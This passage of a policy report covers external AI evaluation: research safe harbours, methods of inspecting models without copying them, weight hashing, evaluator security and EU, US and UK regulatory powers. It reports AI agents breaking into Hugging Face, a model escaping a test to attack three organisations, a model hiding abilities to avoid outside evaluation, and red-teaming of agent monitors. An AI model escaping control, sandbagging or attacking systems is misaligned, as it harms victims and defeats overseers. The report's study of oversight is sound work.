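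Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers because US export controls required it to limit them to American nationals, which it could not do. In SC Magazine UK, software executive Mayur Upadhyaya said that restricting access by nationality "sounds straightforward, but global organisations don't operate that way." Any outsider studying either model would have lost access too.

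The rules on weights have the strongest justification. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, after which no rule could have recovered them. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors as well as poor protection.

### Safe harbours for good-faith research

Researchers who break a company's terms can lose their accounts and face legal consequences. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its models amounted to hacking.

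Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws, treats their work as authorised, and waives any terms of use that would forbid it. Under a technical safe harbour, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and restores any it suspends by mistake.

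In return, researchers may test only the systems that the rules cover, and must not harm users or look at their data. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If there is a dispute, someone checks whether the researcher kept to these rules, so a criminal gains nothing by claiming to be a researcher. The company must not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

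The technical safe harbour is harder to run, because a system that bans accounts automatically cannot easily tell research from misuse. A company could let universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by those researchers, or it could run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. Longpre and colleagues concede that advance approval works badly if a company picks only a few partners or leaves out its critics.

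Neither commitment protects anyone from criminal charges. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries, even to test a filter, and only governments can make an exception. A safe harbour lets researchers test the public product without fear of reprisal from the company, but it doesn't let them see the model's weights or find out what the company uses internally.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up paper by Longpre, Kevin Klyman and others, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect the people who make them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because an attack that works on one model often works on others, so a researcher who told only OpenAI might leave Google's users exposed.

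*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for conditional protection and points out that companies can act without waiting for a law. They can state on their websites that testing is permitted, open reporting channels for a wide range of harms, and promise not to retaliate.

### Which companies offer protection

After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. Other companies' safe harbours covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts. In February 2025, Stanford HAI, a university research institute, found that few companies gave concrete protection to good-faith safety research. The policies for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still barred outsiders from getting past the models' safeguards (jailbreaking) to assess threats to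 national security.

HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms and support researchers if a third party sues them. The announcement describes no appeals process for suspended accounts. It names Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but customers don't adopt the safe harbour automatically. Companies that adopt it can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, so researchers can look for the banner before relying on the safe harbour.

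Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, protects people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and do no more than they need to prove it exists. They must not tell anyone else about it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. The policy works well for a security hole, which is either there or not, but less well for a study of bias, where one bad answer proves little and the researcher needs thousands.

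In March, OpenAI launched a public programme that rewards people for reporting safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). For example, it pays for reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI rewards some of them through separate programmes that researchers must apply to join. The top reward in its biology programme, which OpenAI has doubled to $50,000, is for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. These payments give skilled people a reason to look for serious flaws, but the company still chooses the subjects and who may take part.

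The transparency index is not much help in comparing these policies. Wan and colleagues score whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators, so a company could earn the point by disclosing that it reserves the right to sue them.

### Four ways to inspect without handing over the model

A safe harbour protects inspectors, but white-box inspection must also protect the company's secrets. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a "copy problem": once people receive information, usually nothing technical stops them from passing it on. The methods in the table let an inspector learn something about a model without receiving a copy.

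| Method | Who must trust whom | What can leak | Main cost | Use on large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site room | The company trusts its visitors; they trust it to show them the real systems | Anything they see, overhear or remember | Staff time, vetting and travel | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Research interface | The company trusts its checks on each request; researchers trust it to run the right model | Details that many results reveal together | Building and staffing the service | Yes, on open-weight models |
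| Secure hardware | Both sides trust the chip's maker | Clues from timing or power use | Specialised chips and software | No known outside audit of a leading model |
| Cryptographic proof | Both sides trust the mathematics and the program that implements it | Very little beyond the proven statement | A great deal of computing | Only in research, on medium-sized models |

On-site work has produced the clearest results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Testing a finished model could not have found them, because they were in the monitoring systems. But one person examined part of one company's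 defences, so the pilot is weak evidence of how many other vulnerabilities there were.

A company can control its own building better than a remote laptop, but evaluators who visit may come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping them away from unrelated teams, limiting what they can take out, and agreeing on a period during which they can't work for a competitor. The drawback of such measures is that an evaluator who always has an escort will find it harder to talk frankly with an engineer.

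A research interface lets researchers send instructions to a model that stays on the company's machines. A researcher might ask the interface to run 500 pairs of prompts, record the activations in one layer and return the average difference. The interface checks that the request is allowed, runs it and sends back the result. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call this "de facto white-box" access if researchers can run any computation without copying the weights.

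In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager set out what such a service could offer, including sampling a model's outputs, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They found it largely unclear which functions would help researchers most. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already lets academics run experiments on the internals of open-weight models, including one with 405 billion weights, so the technique works at scale. For a closed model, the company would also have to stop people from combining many harmless results into something valuable. Hurel and colleagues cite a study in which researchers stole part of a commercial language model using only its ordinary customer interface.

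Secure hardware reduces how much a developer and an outside evaluator have to trust each other. Part of a chip keeps its contents encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. Before anyone sends it data, the chip produces a signed statement of which program it is running. The developer then sends encrypted weights, the evaluator sends encrypted test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. Neither side sees the other's data, so the developer can't train its next model to pass those questions.

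Tlaie and Farrell considered this method the most promising way to protect a model during a remote inspection, but wrote in March 2025 that nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of weights. Nvidia's H100 and later chips have a secure mode, so model size is probably no longer the main obstacle. Highly skilled attackers might still work out secrets from a chip's timing or power use. The method also suits fixed tests better than exploration, because both sides have to approve the program in advance.

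A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could prove, for instance, that a secret model answered at least 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The evaluator could check the proof with a short calculation and without seeing the weights, but producing it takes far more computing. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 questions would take more than ten days, and the leading models are far larger. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, is further from being practical.

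Besides being costly, proofs can settle only questions that someone wrote down beforehand, whereas an on-site evaluator can ask an engineer what an odd log entry means.

### What a fingerprint of the weights proves

Suppose an auditor has inspected a model about the size of Inkling, whose weights take up nearly two terabytes. The auditor wants to be able to check later that the company is still using the same model.

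Before the inspection, the company runs the weights file through SHA-256, a standard hash function that computes a 256-bit number from the file, and publishes the result. The auditor repeats the calculation on the file under inspection to confirm that it matches. At a gigabyte per second, this takes about half an hour for a 1.8-terabyte file. Six months later, the auditor hashes the file on a server used for customers and compares the two numbers to check that the company is still using the model that was inspected.

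If the two hashes match, the files are identical. Changing even one weight would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A rival also has no practical way to reconstruct the weights from the published hash. But the company could do several things in those six months that would go undetected or make the comparison misleading.

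| What the company does after the inspection | Does the hash match? | Does the product behave the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tunes the model and saves new weights | No | No |
| Compresses the weights to make the model cheaper to run | No | Almost |
| Leaves the weights alone and adds a low-rank update from a separate file | Yes | No |
| Changes the standing instructions or the safety filter | Yes | No |
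| Keeps the inspected file on the server but answers customers with another model | Yes | No |

Compression causes a false alarm, which the auditor can avoid by inspecting and hashing the compressed version that customers use. The cases in the last three rows are more serious because the auditor would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. For example, a company could change the model's behaviour without changing the published hash by loading a small low-rank update from a separate file.

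The company could deal with the fourth and fifth rows by hashing everything that affects an answer, including updates, instructions, filters and the surrounding code. It would then have to publish a new hash whenever any of these changed. That might be every day for a busy product, but the auditor would at least know when to inspect it again.

A hash identifies a file but can't show which model produced an answer, so it isn't enough for the last row. Secure hardware could sign a statement of which weights it had loaded, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular answer came from the weights with the published hash. Bluemke and colleagues imagine a public register of audited models that users could check their answers against, to confirm that a listed model produced them. Until something like this works at scale, an auditor can visit servers unannounced. If 1% of the servers run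 a different model, checking 100 at random has a 63% chance of catching at least one.

Even a perfect match doesn't show whether the inspection was done well, and it provides no information about the company's other models. For example, a hash of the public version of ChatGPT would have revealed nothing about the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### The burden on evaluators

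Companies also expect evaluators to protect what they learn. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers check an evaluator's security before granting any access. They cite an August 2025 incident in which thieves stole login tokens from Salesloft, a software supplier, and used them to take large amounts of data belonging to Salesforce customers. Attackers could similarly use an AI evaluator's access to steal from a developer.

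METR has published the measures it used to protect confidential information as of February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to secret models that companies share with METR by animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the people working on an evaluation can see what its model writes. New employees go through background checks and practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations. The policy lists easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or confirming that METR does not have access to something.

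METR staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials, mostly from approved devices, and can run only approved programs. Software watches for suspicious activity and escalates any alert not resolved within 12 hours. METR arranges security testing and audits at least once a year, and has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an accountant has examined the design of its controls as of a particular date.

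The secrecy also limits METR's staff to public information when they comment publicly on AI companies, and the policy asks them to avoid sweeping statements such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". The rule prevents accidental leaks, but it means some of the best-informed people outside the companies must stay out of arguments they could settle.

Two academics with a small grant can't do all this. They have no security staff, their university may not let them lock down its computers, and an outside certification can cost tens of thousands of dollars. If every company demanded METR's standards for every kind of access, only a handful of organisations could inspect anything, and many would depend on good relations with the companies, as METR does. Longpre and colleagues already had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get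 into its access programmes, and that people without such contacts sometimes heard nothing back.

The demands are reasonable for people who handle secret weights or work with unreleased models. They make little sense for a researcher who sends questions to a public chatbot that anyone can pay to use. Hurel and colleagues broadly support matching safeguards to the type of access. Their ratings, which they call indicative and base on workshops and published evidence, put permission to change a model's internals at the highest risk and asking questions among the lowest. That ranking is hard to dispute, even though Google funded the project.

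Companies can also take on more of the security burden. An evaluator who works on the company's premises and devices, as OpenAI requires, doesn't need to build a secure laboratory. A research interface could also spare people who can't move to San Francisco for three months from having to build one, and a university could vet them once for several companies. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs would help small groups most, because a company wouldn't have to trust them. For now, independent researchers who want to look inside a model mostly use open-weight models, which they can study without an account that a company could suspend.

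## Legal powers to demand information, access and changes

A company cannot dismiss a regulator the way it can suspend a researcher's account or let an evaluator's contract lapse. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic refused to give a committee of British MPs the full version of METR's report, and the committee's chair asked again. The European Commission could have demanded a copy if it had needed the report to check whether Anthropic was complying with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic would have risked a fine by refusing.

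Officials with such powers also face limits that an invited evaluator does not. They must state the legal basis and purpose of a demand, stay within what the law covers, and defend their decisions in court if the company challenges them. METR could study how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a regulator would first have had to connect the question to a legal duty.

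### The AI Act's duties and powers

Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, including its architecture, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used. On request, they must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office can therefore obtain many of the facts that companies withheld from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Developers must also inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

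**Extra duties for the most capable models.** Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", those whose advanced abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

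**Requests for information.** Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). In June 2026, the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists, who can ask it to send such a request.

**Evaluations.** If the answers are not enough, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, allowing officials to ask for the weights, the machines that host the model, the ability to inspect and alter its state while it is running, and every level of access that the company's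 employees have. The Commission can order roughly the access that Altman promised evaluators, and that critics say OpenAI has not delivered.

The same rules forbid technical restrictions that would materially impede an evaluation. The Commission can also make a company switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, as far as the evaluation requires, so that the company doesn't learn the test questions. This carries a risk, because companies also use logs to detect hijacked accounts.

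The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the people with the most relevant experience will have to account for the most ties to developers.

**Orders to change or remove a model.** Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer makes the change, so officials do not need to know how to retrain a model, but they do need to inspect the result. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious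 damage.

These orders reach only the European market. A withdrawal could take a chatbot away from people in Lisbon while the company's staff kept using the model in California. A recall would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

**Confidentiality and fines.** Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to ask only for data they strictly need. Under Article 101, a developer can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue for refusing access, ignoring an order, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The two figures are equal for a company with revenue of €500 million, and €15 million is more than 15 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

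| Article | Duty or power | Condition it serves | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Keep documentation; publish a training summary | Observation, and some inspection of data | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| 55 | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Observation | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack |
| 91 | Request documents and information | Observation | Requests sent since August 2026 |
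| 92 | Evaluate a model | Inspection | None announced |
| 93 | Order changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Modification | None announced |
| 78 | Keep companies' secrets | All three, by making disclosure safer | Applies to the replies to requests |
| 101 | Fine developers | All three, by penalising refusal | None announced |

### When a company may do without outside evaluators

The commitment to hire outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the AI Act itself. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

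A company that signs this chapter agrees to have independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own internal testing. The company chooses the outsiders, who must know the subject, have experience testing models and protect confidential information.

The company may skip them in two cases. The first is when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The company must understand both models well, and the new one must score no higher on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities. This exception saves effort on minor updates, but a model that hides its abilities could qualify.

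The second exception applies if the company searched early and still found no qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In 2025, few organisations did such work, so a company could realistically have failed to find an evaluator. The exception is harder to justify for a company such as OpenAI, which now has several evaluators in its offices.

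After release, signatories also agree to give outside researchers free access to their most capable models, including chains of thought and, where one exists, a version with few safeguards. They promise not to sue or retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of a flaw by more than 30 business days. This resembles the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and researchers can complain to a regulator if a company breaks its promises.

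The code gives officials more information than it gives the public. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they release the model. The report has no redactions unless a national security law requires them. Signatories also agree to report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. By 2026, according to the European Commission, "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models had signed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and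 show in some other way that it does.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The month before, the EU had amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), this postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

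The amendments strengthened the AI Office in one respect. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office now also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, or that come from the same corporate group as the model they run on. It can therefore examine a chatbot's filters and surrounding software as well as the model. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has separately designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so the EU's law on online platforms also applies to it.

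The AI Office said it preferred technical discussions with developers and would use its formal powers where these were not sufficient. It began using those powers within weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler had found the office's earlier approach very cooperative. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who can point officials to records they would not otherwise know to request.

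Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions dealt with preventing people or AI from stealing a model. Officials also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that does not reply can expect a second request and then a fine.

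The requests soon turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

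In September, a Commission spokesman said that officials could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore used its power to request information, but has not announced any use of its powers to inspect or change a model.

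### Whether the Act covers internal tests

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that was never intended for release. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that such tests are outside the Commission's authority.

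The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose. The agents did act in the real world when they attacked Hugging Face, but nobody had planned for them to do so.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The argument is strongest for a model that the company also sells. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could matter whether that model was already on the European market in July. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI also notified the EU of the attack under the Act, though a company may do that as a precaution without accepting that it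 had to.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers over a model begin at release. Until the EU amended the AI Act, outsiders could then examine a model that a company never sells in Europe only if the company agreed to give them access.

### Subpoenas and deleted models in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies. The agency reportedly asked for documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

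These demands are compulsory, unlike the pledges in the White House Accord. If a company contests one, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The agency can use internal documents to check whether a company's public statements about safety were true, which gives it a much better view than most outsiders have. But it can only look for deception or unfair harm to consumers. A company that never claimed to have tested its model for a certain danger may not have deceived anyone by failing to test for it. The new laws in California and New York fill some of this gap, mainly by requiring reports.

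Unlike the Commission, the FTC has made companies delete models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete those photos and the models trained on customers' pictures. The weight-loss company WW accepted similar terms in 2022 over an app that had collected children's data without parental permission, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did so in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

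Deletion does not depend on unreliable unlearning methods. A regulator that orders deletion has to show only that the company used the data unlawfully, not how the data affected the model.

None of these orders covered a foundation model. Everalbum had to delete a facial recognition system, but the same remedy could force a leading developer to delete its main product because of a tiny share of the training data. Courts and regulators would probably hesitate to order that. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, it promised to destroy the pirated files but did not have to delete any model.

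A deletion order would also have to specify how far it extends. If a court ordered the deletion of GPT-5.4 and everything derived from it, GPT-6 Astra might have to be deleted too, because it was trained partly on text GPT-5.4 generated. Officials would then need records of what each model was trained on.

### Britain's institute has no power to compel

The UK's AI Security Institute has the opposite problem from the AI Office. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has tested many leading models before release. But it is part of a government department and has no legal right to enter a company's premises, inspect a model or stop a release. When it could not check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, it could not require OpenAI to delay the release.

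The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact", which would cover disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November.

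An agreement between governments could commit companies' home countries to allow such checks, which would help because most leading developers are American. But Parliament would still have to give the institute the right to demand a checkpoint from OpenAI.

Relying on voluntary cooperation has some advantages. A company may give a team of scientists information that it would give a regulator only after its lawyers had reviewed it. The institute can also ask about any danger, whether or not a statute covers it. But, like METR, it has to keep companies willing to talk to it, and a developer with a dangerous model has the most reason to refuse.

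### Whether regulators have enough staff

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing and budget inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

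METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how many people an inspection takes. It needed about two and a half people for eleven weeks, or some 28 weeks of one person's work. Forty people have about 1,800 working weeks a year. If they spent a quarter of that time on inspections of this size, they could finish around 16 a year.

That would be enough to look closely at each leading developer more than once, but not to follow every training run as it happened. The estimate assumes that officials are as skilled as METR's researchers and that companies cooperate as well as Anthropic did. A company that disputed each request could take up far more of the officials' time. The staff also have to read dozens of replies about copyright and a growing number of incident reports.

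The shortage therefore hinders continuous supervision most. It may also explain why officials have begun with questions, which take them little effort and leave most of the work to the company. The weakness of this approach is that the answers also come from the company. The Future Society, Pour Demain and others made this point in a November open letter to EU leaders, described in Uuk's newsletter. They want the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it, such as how much computing power they used and how their models did in tests.

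The Commission can hire outside experts, and the scientific panel includes people who have worked on advanced AI and technical auditing. In July, Virkkunen announced a programme to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, which should be operational by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The industry could help pay for oversight. New York will charge large developers for their supervision, and the EU already charges very large online platforms under a different law, but the AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no such fee for developers of general-purpose models.

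### Leaks and delays

Companies have reason to worry about whether a regulator can keep their secrets safe. In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, which had handled drug companies' secrets for 25 years, and took Covid-19 vaccine documents that later appeared online. The AI Office has held formal powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how well it would protect a leading model's weights.

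Officials can inspect the weights on the company's machines, as embedded evaluators do, without taking them away. Before appointing an expert, the European Commission must assess the person's security arrangements, and it can end the appointment if these fail. In formal proceedings, it can also make a company justify each claim of secrecy document by document and describe each redaction in terms that are safe to share. If the company does not do this in time, officials may treat the information as not confidential. A company that gave one general reason for every redaction, as Anthropic did to the British committee, could lose its claim under these rules.

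There is less evidence so far that regulators will slow development. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Commission has not announced any order to hold one back. But Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant expense and change how it designs its models, according to Axios. Nobody has measured how much time developers have lost to either set of inquiries.

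In Europe, worries about competitiveness seem to have slowed the regulator more than the companies. Uuk's October newsletter summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which found that these worries had slowed the AI Act's implementation, while limits on staff and money hampered its enforcement. Companies could face more delay if the Commission used its power to keep a model off the market before finishing an investigation. A mistake would deprive Europeans of a useful product and cost the developer sales. But the Commission can use this power only where it sees an urgent risk of serious damage, when some delay is intended.
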